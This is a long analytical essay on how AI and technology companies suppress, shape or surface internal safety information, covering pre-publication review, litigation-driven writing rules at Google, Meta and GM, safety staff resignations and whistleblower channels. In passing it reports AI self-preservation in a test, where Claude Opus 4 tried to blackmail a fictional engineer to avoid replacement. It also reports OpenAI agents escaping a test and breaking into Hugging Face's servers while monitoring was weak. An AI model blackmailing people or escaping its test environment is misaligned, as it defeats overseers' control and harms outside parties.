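Companies have sound reasons to review research before publishing it. A paper may describe a security flaw that nobody has fixed, explain how to get a model to help with a weapon, or reveal a training method that cost millions of dollars to develop. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives misuse and commercial sensitivity, including details of the company's computing power and training, as reasons for not publishing everything that bears on safety. Review can also catch mistakes, which can mislead many people when a paper comes from a famous laboratory. Dean said that Google wanted its review to be as rigorous as a journal's.

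To tell these reasons from a wish to look good, one can ask whether reviewers would have made the same decision about a favourable result. A training method is equally useful to a rival whether the paper's findings about the model are good or bad, so an embargo on such methods passes this test. Blocking a comparison because Gemini, Google's model, performed poorly would fail it. Delaying publication of a flaw in a rival's model for a few weeks gives the rival time to fix it, but a wish not to seem hostile would be a reason never to publish it.

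The reason also limits what reviewers need to change. If the engineer's paper on lethal doses includes a prompt that reliably defeats the chatbot's safeguards, they can ask the engineer to remove the prompt, but they don't need to remove the rate of dangerous answers. Likewise, protecting trade secrets didn't require Google's authors to turn a list of dangers into a list of benefits.

### When companies publish bad news about themselves

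AI companies do publish findings that embarrass them. Many appear in *system cards* or *model cards*, documents in which a developer describes a model's tests and risks. According to the newsletter Obsolete, OpenAI and Anthropic had each reported by April 2025 that their best models were close to being able to meaningfully help non-experts make biological weapons. The next month, Anthropic reported in the system card for Claude Opus 4 that the model often tried to blackmail a fictional engineer in a test where it faced replacement.

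Some of this may be good advertising, since a model that could help make a weapon is also capable. Brundage noted that people often dismiss warnings from the industry as hype. The blackmail result is harder to explain this way, because few customers want a model that threatens engineers. Anthropic's *Research* page also lists 50 posts by its alignment team, which studies the risks of AI models, and 39 by the team that stress-tests them. These totals are evidence against a general ban on publishing bad news, but they leave out whatever the company decided not to publish.

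System cards may be more candid than other company research because outsiders expect them. When Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card, journalists noticed within weeks. A spokesperson said on April 2 that the card was coming, but it still hadn't appeared a week later, according to Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025). That August, 60 British lawmakers signed a letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its safety commitments (Nolan, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, 2025). Outsiders aren't waiting for any particular OpenAI study of job losses in the same way, so the company would face much less criticism for shelving one.

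Even this pressure is limited because companies decide which products need a report. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. The company had released Deep Research, a tool for searching the web, weeks before publishing a safety report in which it called the tool a frontier model.

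## Rules about what employees put in writing

Most of what a company decides not to publish stays in its files, where an opponent in a lawsuit can demand it in discovery. This includes emails, chat messages, draft slides and comments on shared documents. Once a company reasonably expects a lawsuit, it must stop deleting relevant material, and it usually sends staff an instruction to do so, called a litigation hold.

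### How a warning becomes evidence

Suppose the engineer who found the lethal doses writes to a manager in March, "This will kill someone." The firm launches the chatbot anyway, and a patient dies in June. The message helps the family prove that the firm knew about the danger before the death. In many American states, a jury that thinks a company knowingly ignored a danger can add punitive damages, which are meant to punish the company rather than compensate the family. If the engineer had only said this aloud, the family would have to rely on the engineer's and the manager's memories.

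A hypothetical example shows why a company lawyer might prefer spoken warnings to written ones. Suppose a manager who hears a warning in person gets the fault fixed half the time, and an unfixed fault costs the company $10 million. The expected cost is $5 million. A written warning is harder to ignore and raises the chance of a fix to 70%, but if the company fails to act on it, a jury doubles the cost to $20 million. The expected cost is then 0.3 × $20 million, or $6 million. The written warning cuts the chance that the fault stays in the product from 50% to 30%, but leaves the company $1 million worse off on average, even before it pays for any fixes. On the same assumptions, written warnings would save the company money if it fixed more than three-quarters of the faults they reported.

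After a damaging document hurts a company in court, the company has an obvious reason to teach staff not to write another. Its files then look less incriminating to a court, but executives read many of the same files. If an employee writes "dosage responses may benefit from further review" instead of "This will kill someone", a vice-president with 40 such reports to read has no particular reason to look closely at this one.

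### Google's rules for writing

Google developed its rules over about 15 years. The New York Times later reported that in 2008, while regulators were examining a planned advertising deal with Yahoo, Google told staff in a memo to think twice before writing to each other about sensitive subjects. Google also changed its internal chat so that messages disappeared after a day unless someone turned the history on. A 2011 presentation advised the search team to avoid terms such as "market share" and "dominance", and metaphors about war or sport.

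Google's "Communicate with Care" training also told employees to address emails to a lawyer, mark them as privileged and ask the lawyer a question, according to 404 Media. Copying a lawyer doesn't make a message privileged if nobody wants legal advice, but it lets the company withhold the message until the other side challenges the label, and challenging thousands of labels is slow. Edelman's *Google Discovery Violations in In re Google Digital Advertising Antitrust Litigation*, which is highly critical of the company, notes that Pichai, the chief executive, admitted marking emails as privileged when he wasn't seeking legal advice.

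Google said it deleted chats because it wanted to keep useful data and discard trivia, and that a passing chat message is much like a phone call. This is a fair argument for a company that doesn't expect a lawsuit, since firms aren't generally expected to record every conversation, but it is much weaker for employees already under a litigation hold.

Three federal judges have examined these habits.

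The first was James Donato, in a case that Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, brought over Google's app store. In 2023 he found that Google had intentionally failed to preserve relevant chats, having left employees to decide which ones to keep. As a penalty, he told jurors they could infer that the missing messages would have hurt Google. The instruction left that choice to them, although Legal Dive quotes a report that he told them to "assume" it. The jurors deliberated for less than four hours and found for Epic on every count, though nobody can say how much the missing chats contributed.

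Judge Amit Mehta ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. He wrote that the company had "trained its employees, rather effectively, not to create 'bad' evidence", as quoted in The Star's *In landmark Google ruling, a warning to companies about preserving evidence* (2024). He imposed no penalty for the missing chats because they wouldn't have changed his conclusions, but warned that Google might not escape a penalty next time.

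Leonie Brinkema, the judge in the case about Google's advertising technology, reportedly said at a hearing that the company had given staff a "wink and a nod" not to keep evidence. In April 2025 she ruled that Google had illegally monopolised two advertising markets. She thought its handling of evidence, including its misuse of attorney-client privilege, might well deserve a penalty, but she didn't impose one because the surviving documents and testimony were enough to decide the case.

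Google denies mishandling evidence, and it changed its chat policy in 2023 to preserve more messages. But the reasoning in the last two cases gives companies an incentive to delete messages, because they may escape a penalty if the deletions don't affect the result and might win the case if they do.

### Meta's research on children

In 2021, Frances Haugen, a former Meta product manager, leaked internal studies suggesting that Instagram made some teenage girls feel worse about their bodies. Meta "dramatically curtailed" its internal research and data sharing afterwards, according to Platformer.

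In September 2025 several current and former employees gave Congress documents about Meta's research on children who use virtual reality. Two former researchers, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, told a Senate subcommittee that lawyers had shaped or blocked this research. The Washington Post, which saw the documents, reported that weeks after Haugen's leak Meta had suggested researchers could make sensitive work less risky by involving lawyers, so that privilege would cover their messages, or by describing findings more vaguely and avoiding words such as "illegal". Sattizahn also said a manager had made him delete the recording of an interview in which a teenager said strangers had sexually propositioned his younger brother in virtual reality.

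Meta replied that the employees had picked documents to fit a false story. It said it had approved nearly 180 studies related to its virtual-reality division since the start of 2022, on subjects including young people's safety. It also said that privacy rules require a company to delete data from children under 13 if it doesn't have a parent's consent. That could justify deleting the brother's details but not the finding, which Meta could have kept as an anonymous note.

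In the District of Columbia's lawsuit against Meta over harm to teenagers, Meta handed over four documents in discovery, then tried to take them back as privileged. They were messages from 2022 and 2023 in which researchers passed on what lawyers had told them. On October 23, 2025, Judge Yvonne Williams of the Superior Court of the District of Columbia refused to let Meta withhold them (*Order Granting the District's Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege*). She applied the crime-fraud exception, under which privilege doesn't protect advice that a client uses to commit a crime, a fraud or similar misconduct. She wrote that Meta's lawyers had told researchers to "remove", "block" and "limit" their work in order to reduce the company's liability, when Meta already faced related lawsuits.

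Meta disagreed with the ruling and said that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed", according to Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*. In January 2026, two California courts that had examined the same documents declined to apply the exception. *An Attorney-Client Communication Advising Spoliation is Not Privileged* (Berman, 2026) sets out the federal court's reasoning. That reasoning differs from Williams's on each document, partly because the two courts applied different law. The study in the first row, MYST, was about teenagers.

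| Messages about | District of Columbia court | Federal court in California |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of the MYST study (two documents) | Lawyers advised removing passages that showed Meta knew teenagers were vulnerable | Staff discussed changing the wording but in the end kept it, and seven versions survive |
| Design of the research | Lawyers tried to block or redesign work on mental-health harm because of lawsuits | Staff discussed a redesign with lawyers, and two disputed messages had nothing to do with altering evidence |
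| Slides on harmful content that teenagers see | Lawyers advised on a presentation that researchers planned to give to executives | The slides changed, but the earlier versions survive |

The federal court mainly considered whether Meta had destroyed evidence, and it had good grounds to find that the company hadn't. But the slides were for executives, and an executive at the presentation probably saw only the last version, while plaintiffs can compare it with the first. When lawyers talk researchers out of doing a study, there is no earlier version for anyone to compare. It isn't clear from the published rulings how the slides changed, so the lawyers may have removed a clear warning or only an exaggeration.

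Williams's ruling is also narrower than some headlines suggested. She found probable cause to believe that Meta had acted on the advice to commit misconduct, but said in a footnote that she wasn't deciding whether it had. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Case Updates* (2026) reports that the District's appeals court refused to overturn her order in July 2026 because it saw no "clear and indisputable error". That standard is hard to meet, so the refusal doesn't mean that the appeals judges agreed with her.

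They may never have to decide, because Meta settled with 47 states on August 26, 2026, ending a trial in Oakland a week after it began. Meta agreed to pay $17 billion, about a month's revenue, and to add safety features for children, according to the Associated Press' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). A judge approved the deal, which also covers the District of Columbia, the same day, according to *Judge Approves $17B Settlement In Meta Social Media Addiction MDL* (Mealey's, 2026). Thousands of lawsuits by individuals and school districts continue, so another court may still examine what the lawyers did. In New Mexico, a jury had already found that Meta knowingly concealed information about child sexual exploitation on its platforms, Good Morning America reported.

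According to the privacy group EPIC, the states relied heavily on Meta's own research and messages, which they had obtained through discovery. Other companies could easily conclude that it is cheaper not to do such research. The settlement partly counters this by setting up an independent foundation to study social media with data from consenting users. The foundation can publish findings that Meta's lawyers would have preferred not to have on file, but it won't know about features that Meta hasn't launched.

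### AI companies in court

Copyright lawsuits have begun to raise the same questions about AI companies. Authors suing OpenAI wanted to know why it had deleted two datasets of pirated books. OpenAI claimed privilege over a Slack channel where staff had discussed the deletion. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang read the messages and ruled in November 2025 that most were not privileged, because nobody in them had asked for or given legal advice. OpenAI said it would appeal. Its privilege claim resembles Google's habit of copying lawyers on messages, although one channel is much weaker evidence than a company-wide training course.

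Meta has faced a similar challenge in *Kadrey v. Meta*, a suit by authors whose books it used to train AI. The plaintiffs argued that privilege didn't cover the passages Meta had blacked out in one document and that, if it did, the crime-fraud exception applied. The judge read the document privately to consider both arguments, according to the *Discovery Order* from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

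Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which went to trial in 2026, gave AI executives a good reason not to keep a journal. Musk accused the company of abandoning its charitable mission, and his lawyers obtained the private journal of Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, through discovery. Brockman had written in 2017 that if OpenAI committed to remaining a non-profit and changed its structure three months later, "it was a lie".

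In the same lawsuit, Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, testified that in 2023 he had used a form of disappearing email to send board members a long memo criticising Altman, because he was afraid it would leak. Deletion helped a critic in this case, since he might not have written the memo if a rule had forced him to leave a permanent copy. None of these disputes was mainly about a warning that a model was dangerous, so they show how AI companies and their leaders handle awkward written records, but not whether they discourage staff from recording hazards.

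### The case for careful writing

Lawyers have a reasonable argument for telling engineers to choose their words carefully. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026), which supported Meta in the District's appeals court, points out that an employee's guess can look like the company's settled view. An engineer who writes "this is negligence" may be using the word loosely, but opposing lawyers will present it to the jury as a confession. The brief also warns that companies will stop asking for frank advice if they can't predict whether it will stay confidential.

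Hindsight makes this worse. Suppose an engineer sends 50 alarmed messages a year and 45 are false alarms, so any one message has a 10% chance of describing a real hazard. After an accident, a lawyer for the victim's family shows the jury the one message that predicted it, and the manager who set it aside looks reckless.

A rule that asks employees for numbers, and for a clear line between fact and opinion, makes their warnings easier to act on. "In 6 of 200 tests, the chatbot recommended a lethal dose to a user who claimed to be a nurse, and I think we should delay the launch" is more useful to an executive than "This will kill someone", and more defensible in court. Google's advice to avoid the term "market share", by contrast, discouraged employees from describing the company's position accurately, however carefully they phrased it.

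### Clean files and Goodhart's law

A court can't observe what a company knew, so it uses what staff wrote as a proxy, and large sums depend on the result. Companies have responded by changing what staff write. This is Goodhart's law in its adversarial form, and the evidence for it is better here than for leaks or complaints. Complaints can fall for many reasons, and outsiders usually have to guess whether managers intended the drop. Google's training material lists words that staff should avoid, and Mehta found that the training worked.

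Cleaner files may well reduce liability, as the lawyers want, but a director who later reads them takes them as a sign that the product is safe.

It is harder to show that these rules have led anyone to make a worse safety decision. The Google cases were about competition, and Google's executives knew how many people used their search engine without reading it in an email. At Meta, executives may have received plain warnings and ignored them. New Mexico's attorney general says they disregarded what their own employees told them. If that is right, blunter slides might have made little difference.

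A 2008 presentation at General Motors gave engineers a list of 69 words and phrases to avoid, including "defect" and "deathtrap", and suggested "does not perform to design" instead. For years GM treated a faulty ignition switch as a matter of customer convenience, although it could cut the engine and disable the airbags. A compensation fund later linked the switch to 124 deaths. Anton Valukas, a lawyer GM hired to investigate, reported in 2014 that some employees took no notes at safety meetings because they thought the company's lawyers didn't want any. But he attributed much of the delay in dealing with the fault to engineers who hadn't understood that the switch also controlled the airbags, and so couldn't have warned of that danger in writing.

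If the surviving versions of Meta's slides became public, a researcher could run a more direct test. The researcher could show the first version to one group of experienced managers and the last version to another, then ask each group what it would change about the product.

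## Resignations and what former employees report

Employees who have given up on changing a company from the inside can resign. Leaving also gives them more freedom to talk, within the limits of any agreements they signed, so much of what outsiders hear about the culture of AI companies comes from people who recently left one.

### Hirschman on exit and voice

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), Albert Hirschman asked how organisations learn of their own decline through exit (leaving) and voice (complaining). Economists had mostly relied on exit, because a firm that loses customers has to improve or close. But Hirschman had seen Nigeria's state railway stay bad despite competition from lorries. The customers who cared most about good service, and would have complained loudest, had switched to lorries. Their departure did little to improve the railway because the government covered its losses.

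An AI company could lose its critics in much the same way if they can easily leave. A safety researcher whom rivals want to hire can quit within weeks, and a rich company can afford a replacement.

Managers have little reason to listen to employees who can't leave, so Hirschman didn't conclude that firms should lock people in. He thought loyalty could help, because people attached to an organisation tend to voice their concerns for a while before they leave.

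After OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in November 2023, the vast majority of staff said they would quit unless he returned, as Platformer recounts, and he was back within five days. Their threat was credible because Microsoft had offered to hire them. Staff who agreed that a launch was dangerous could presumably use the same leverage to oppose it.

Google's staff have had less leverage since the Project Maven protests of 2018. In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for any lawful purpose. Close to 600 employees signed a letter against the deal, and the total later reached about a thousand, according to *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026). Google went ahead anyway. Current and former employees blamed their weaker position partly on layoffs. A former employee who had resigned over Maven said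 that Google had since shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made it harder to organise. Fortune (2026) reported that in May, DeepMind staff were seeking a union to regain some of their leverage.

Hirschman also noticed that some exits are incomplete, because people can still be affected by an organization after they leave it. A diner can simply avoid a bad restaurant, but a researcher who leaves a reckless AI company still has to live in a world with its models. This gives the researcher a reason to stay and argue, or to leave and keep arguing in public.

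### How departures change who is left

Resignations can make a workforce seem less worried even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose 30 of a company's 100 staff are worried about safety. Each year, 30% of the worried staff and 10% of the others leave, and the company hires nobody. After one year, 21 of the remaining 84 staff are worried, so the worried share has fallen from 30% to 25%.

| | Worried | Not worried | Worried share |
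|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 30 | 70 | 30% |
| After one year | 21 | 63 | 25% |
| After two years | 14.7 | 56.7 | 21% |
| Left during the two years | 15.3 | 13.3 | 53% |

An executive who surveys the staff each year sees the share of worried employees fall from 30% to about 21%. If each worried employee files one complaint a year, complaints fall by half. This happens even though the company has not silenced anyone or fixed any problems, and even if every remaining employee is completely frank.

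A journalist who interviews only people who left would overestimate how common worry is, because 53% of them are worried. The executive could get a more accurate estimate by combining the survey with exit interviews.

The departures also affect decisions. If the company picks five staff at random to review each launch, the chance that at least one of them is worried falls from 84% to about 70%.

Real companies hire, and AI companies have hired quickly. David Robinson, who left OpenAI in October 2026, wrote that after three and a half years there he was one of its longest-serving employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). Hiring could reverse the effect if the new employees are worried, or strengthen it if public disputes discourage worried people from applying. No AI company is known to have published figures on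 whether its worried staff leave faster.

### What people say when they leave

Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team for controlling AI systems smarter than people, resigned in May 2024. He wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). He said he had long disagreed with the company's leaders about priorities, and that his team had struggled to get computing power. Altman agreed that OpenAI had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it. The company disbanded the team that month.

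Robinson, who had led the transparency work of OpenAI's safety team and overseen the safety reports for 12 launches, made a similar complaint more than two years later in an essay for The Atlantic. He wrote that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error", looking for problems after release and then improving its safeguards. He argued that this approach guarantees periodic failures, which grow as the models become more capable. As an example, he cited OpenAI's failure to stop its AI from going rogue during testing.

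Robinson praised his former colleagues as smart and hard-working, but said that a company rushing from one launch to the next couldn't take enough care. He wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear power plants, where layers of backup keep one person's mistake from causing a disaster. OpenAI responded that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring of models (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). That same week it shelved the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had failed the company's own safety tests. This counts in OpenAI's favour, though Robinson could reply that a nuclear plant wouldn't rely on catching the fault so late.

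Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI in February 2026, on the day it began testing advertisements in ChatGPT. She had spent two years there working on safety policies and on how the company built and priced its models. People had told the chatbot about their illnesses, relationships and religious doubts because they believed it had no hidden agenda, and she worried that advertisers could use this record to manipulate them, though she didn't think advertising was wrong in itself. She expected the first advertisements to follow OpenAI's rules but thought later ones wouldn't, because the company was creating "strong incentives to override its own rules", as quoted in SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026).

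OpenAI had promised to keep advertisements clearly separate from the chatbot's answers. Altman defended the ads as a way to offer better AI to people who can't afford a subscription. His defense addresses general objections to advertising better than it addresses Hitzig's, since she had proposed other ways to pay for cheap access, such as charging business customers more. The Decoder's *OpenAI researcher quit over ads because she doesn't trust her former employer* also lists her proposal for an independent body with real power over how the company uses data.

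Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after three years of researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. He said that OpenAI's staff hadn't fully grasped what was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff had but were racing to build superintelligence first because they trusted no rival to do it as responsibly. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Neither company immediately replied to the Associated Press, though Anthropic had recently said it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension" (Huamani, 2026, *‘Gambling with our lives’*).

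The most detailed of these accounts is Alex Turner's *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026). Turner, a research scientist, spent about two months trying to prevent the Pentagon deal. He emailed the chief executives of Google's parent company, its cloud business and DeepMind about a related issue, Google's work for immigration enforcement, and got no reply. He helped gather about 250 signatures on a petition and wrote a 25-page proposal for limits on military uses and a body to oversee them. Demis Hassabis, who then ran DeepMind, told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate the proposal. Their deputies seemed keen but said an answer would take months. Google signed the deal before they gave one, and Turner learned of it late at night from a chat group.

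Turner had guessed that Google wouldn't care if 100 ordinary engineers quit but couldn't easily replace a few stars. He therefore concentrated on Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, who had signed a pledge in 2018 not to support lethal autonomous weapons. He also worried that a larger group would break up if Google offered some members big bonuses to stay. His plan applied Hirschman's idea of a credible threat, but it depended on Dean being willing to make the threat, and there is no public sign that he did.

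Google told staff in a memo that it "proudly" works with the US military, and its managers described the arrangement as a responsible way to support national security. The contract says that the AI "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but legal experts told Fortune that this wording doesn't bind the Pentagon.

### Disagreement or restriction?

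These five people objected mainly to how their companies allocated computing power, made money, chose customers or raced their rivals, rather than to being stopped from speaking. Employees can find a decision intolerable even when the company let everyone argue freely about it.

Turner's essay comes closest to a complaint about information control. He understood that Google frowned on staff using large internal channels to organise, so he posted his views in one, noted who had reacted with a heart, and contacted those people privately about the petition. But he could post his views, and more than 125 colleagues responded. His experience is closer to the futility that researchers find in studies of silence, because leaders heard him and didn't change the decision. An anonymous DeepMind researcher told Fortune that many colleagues didn't know about the deal because Google had never clearly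 announced it, which suggests that a lack of information also limited dissent.

Hitzig wrote that OpenAI seemed to have stopped asking the questions she had joined to help answer, according to Madhyamam's *OpenAI researcher quits over ChatGPT ads, warns of Facebook-style drift*. If so, an employee might have been free to raise those questions but found nobody interested.

Other former employees have complained about restrictions, including OpenAI's old exit agreements and its limits on publishing research. The problem is probably more common than public resignations suggest, because former employees whose contracts keep them silent don't write about it publicly.

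### Should worried staff leave?

In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (October 8, 2026), the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio urged safety-minded employees to quit. Coxon had also called on other researchers to follow him in leaving, or at least consider demanding different conditions.

There is a good case for leaving. Safety researchers make a company's models more useful as well as safer, and their presence reassures customers and governments. If they think the whole enterprise is reckless, they may be advancing it by staying. Turner adds that when people promise never to support something and then stay while their company does it, their next promise is less believable.

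Staying can also change the critic. Hirschman discussed officials in Lyndon Johnson's administration who opposed the Vietnam War but stayed in their jobs. Colleagues came to expect their objections and could feel that they had heard both sides, while the policy continued. He also saw that such people can easily justify staying, because the worse a policy gets, the more important it seems to have someone inside who might prevent something worse.

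On the other hand, companies need employees to test their models, and the people who replace those who leave may care less about hazards. If OpenAI's testers had all resigned in September, there might have been nobody to show that GPT-6.1 Astra wasn't ready. Turner acknowledges a similar case at Google, which dropped out of a Pentagon contest for drone-swarm technology in February 2026 after an internal ethics review.

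Hassabis has made this argument about his own role. Turner quotes an interview for a book about DeepMind in which Hassabis said that being "at the table" lets him help decide safety issues when they arise. Turner replies that Hassabis was at the table for the Pentagon deal and that the deal contains no binding limits. This is a fair objection to relying on one person's influence, but it doesn't show that Hassabis achieved nothing, because outsiders can't see any deals he may have prevented.

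Whether to stay depends largely on what the person can affect. A tester who can delay a launch has a stronger reason to stay than a researcher whose reports nobody reads. When 15 worried people leave one by one over two years, the company loses its critics and management barely notices, but if they tell the chief executive together what would make them leave, they might win changes. Writing down those conditions in advance would also protect them from Hirschman's trap, because it is harder to keep finding new reasons to stay once the conditions for leaving have been met.

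Leaving later, for whatever reason, doesn't have the same effect. Dean left Google in August 2026 to start a company with three colleagues, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026). Google had already signed the Pentagon deal by then. Turner welcomed the departure as consistent with Dean's pledge, but noted that nothing public connected it to the deal.

### How to weigh a former employee's account

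Former employees who publish resignation essays chose both to leave and to write, so they are not a representative sample of staff. Suppose a company of 3,000 people loses 10% of its staff a year. If 1% of those 300 leavers would publish a scathing essay about almost any employer, the company will face three such essays a year however well it behaves. The number of essays is therefore weak evidence of how a company behaves, and one has to look at what the writers saw.

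Lists of departures have the same weakness. Gizmodo's *Yet Another Safety Leader at OpenAI Has Left* names several safety leaders who left the company between 2024 and July 2026, but judging whether that is unusual requires knowing how quickly OpenAI's other senior staff leave. People also leave for different reasons. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* groups Hitzig's resignation with those of two xAI founders in the same week, although the founders posted friendly farewells and Elon Musk suggested that he had pushed them out.

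Some accounts are vague. Platformer found the charges in the 2024 "Right to Warn" letter thin. In the accompanying New York Times article, Daniel Kokotajlo's only specific complaint was about Microsoft's testing of an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine. Microsoft denied the claim but later acknowledged to the Times that it had run small tests in India without prior review by its joint safety board with OpenAI. Specific claims give reporters something to check, even when a company denies them.

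Confidentiality agreements may explain some of the vagueness in these accounts, but some former employees may have nothing specific to report. A company that thinks a former employee is bluffing could release them from confidentiality about one named incident.

Personal interest can bias an account in either direction. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reports that Leike soon joined Anthropic, as did John Schulman, an OpenAI founder who left that August. People who work for a rival have a reason to criticise their old employer, though they may also have chosen the rival because they believed the criticism. *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿, notes that some readers of Robinson's essay wanted everyone who resigns on grounds of conscience to disclose how much company stock they own and have sold. Disclosure would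 help, but a large holding could make the criticism more credible, because someone who still owns shares loses money if their criticism lowers the price.

Turner said that he was unemployed and had declined an approach from OpenAI's safety team, which makes a commercial motive less likely. He also warned readers that they couldn't verify his descriptions of private conversations and should "weight them accordingly". His account of the contract is the easiest part to trust, because journalists and lawyers examined its terms separately. His belief that Dean never threatened to resign is much less well supported, because he infers it mainly from the lack of binding limits in the deal, and Google might have signed the same deal after a threat.

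Memory is also a problem, because people who gave up a good job have a reason to remember it as worse than it was, and people who stayed have the opposite reason. Documents written at the time are less likely to be biased by what happened later. Turner says that while senior managers were assuring him Google wouldn't give in, he shared a memo predicting that it would. Colleagues who kept a copy could confirm its date and what it predicted.

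Several witnesses provide stronger evidence than one if they learned what they report independently. Suppose a reader thinks a company is as likely to rush its safety tests as not. A former tester says that it does, and testers are twice as likely to say this if it is true than if it is false. The odds rise from 1:1 to 2:1, a probability of 67%. If three testers each report rushing they saw themselves, the odds are 8:1, or 89%. If two of them are only repeating what the first told them, the odds stay at about 2:1.

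By this standard, the evidence that OpenAI has often put speed ahead of caution is fairly good. Leike and Robinson did different jobs and left more than two years apart. Robinson probably knew what Leike had said, but he also had his own experience of 12 launches. About half a dozen people also told Fortune in 2024 that Leike's team never received the share of computing power OpenAI had publicly promised it. None of this shows how dangerous any particular model was when OpenAI released it.

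### Employees who speak openly and stay

Some employees criticise their companies in public without resigning. After Coxon resigned, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was right that Anthropic's staff really believe AI could kill everyone. He estimated the probability of this at above 10% within the next decade. He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to get one, according to Nolan (2026), *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*.

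Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic team, said in a personal capacity that more senior employees tend to be more concerned. If he is right, the selection example may describe Anthropic poorly. Worried people may be promoted there instead of leaving, or people may become more worried as they learn more. His remark is an impression, though, and it concerns seniority rather than length of service.

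Employees of AI companies other than Anthropic have also voiced criticism openly. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter calling for tools to slow down automated AI development. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at DeepMind, told Bloomberg under her own name that Google had responded to concerns about the Pentagon deal by encouraging staff to trust its leaders, and had left everything "very broad". About 20 directors, senior directors and vice-presidents were among those who openly signed the letter against classified work, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*.

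These statements are good evidence that AI companies don't silence everyone who disagrees with them. But some kinds of disagreement are easier to voice than others. Anthropic's leaders have long warned about catastrophic risks, so an employee who repeats such warnings isn't contradicting the company. Hubinger's remark about the missing plan is more awkward for Anthropic, especially as it had filed to sell shares to the public, so his willingness to make it is stronger evidence.

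Hubinger is also a well-known researcher whose dismissal would make news, so his freedom to speak is weak evidence that a junior engineer could do the same. If a junior engineer wrote publicly that Anthropic had released a particular model too early, and still worked there a year later, that would be better evidence that the company's openness extends further.

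## Internal reporting channels and whistleblower law

A junior engineer who is afraid to criticise a launch in public can still report a hazard privately. Large companies offer several ways to do this, and whistleblower laws protect some of the people who use them.

### Where a warning can stop

Most employees who report a problem go to their manager first. The engineer who found the lethal doses tells the product manager, who can get the fault fixed, pass the warning up, or keep asking for more tests until the medical chatbot has launched. The manager may sincerely want the extra tests, which makes the delay hard for the engineer to challenge.

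A hotline lets the engineer report a concern without going through the manager. Many firms pay an outside company to take anonymous calls and messages, but someone inside the firm still decides how to respond. That person may have spent a career investigating expense fraud and harassment, and may not know whether six lethal answers in 200 tests is a lot. Anonymity also offers little protection when only four people ran the tests, because it is easy to guess who made the report.

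OpenAI told senators in July 2024 that it had opened an anonymous "Integrity Line" that March for concerns including AI safety. The next month, a letter to Sam Altman published by Senator Warren's office (2024) asked how many reports the line had received, how many had reached the board, what had come of them, and whether OpenAI had disciplined anyone who made one. OpenAI does not appear to have published the answers, so outsiders cannot tell whether the reports lead to any action.

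A safety committee should understand test results better than a hotline's staff would, but it needs time to read them. According to the Sun Journal, OpenAI warned its new Safety Advisory Group before launching GPT-4o in May 2024 that the group would have limited time to analyse the results. The group reviews a scorecard of risks and advises the company's leaders. OpenAI planned to launch an earlier version it had already tested if anything alarming turned up, and it promised to allow more time in future. The fallback was a sensible precaution, but a committee that sees results a few days before a launch has to be very sure of itself to object.

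The board can overrule the chief executive but depends on the chief executive for most of what it knows. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, has said that the board heard nothing in advance about the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, VentureBeat reported. Employees can write to directors themselves. Leopold Aschenbrenner sent OpenAI's board a memo about the company's security, and OpenAI later dismissed him, though it says the dismissal was unrelated. He wrote the memo after a hacker's break-in that OpenAI had described to staff in April 2023 but not to the public or the FBI, according to Fortune (2024). Directors who act on what they learn also risk losing their seats, as three of the four who voted to remove Altman in November 2023 did when he came back.

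A regulator can demand documents that a director might never see. But it may decide that a chatbot isn't a medical device, or have no one who can interpret the tests. It also usually can't do much unless it finds that the firm broke a rule.

### The warnings before the Hugging Face breach

Two OpenAI employees told executives that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models in testing, months before its AI agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026. The executives answered that they needed quick testing to keep to the release schedule. Constantin reported that this account comes from House Democrats' October 29 letter to Altman, which cites The New York Times.

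If the account is right, the two employees noticed a hazard and described it in good time to people with the power to fix it. A better hotline or a stronger promise not to retaliate would have added nothing. Research on employee silence finds that many people keep quiet because they expect a warning to change nothing, and colleagues who heard about this reply would have had good reason to expect that.

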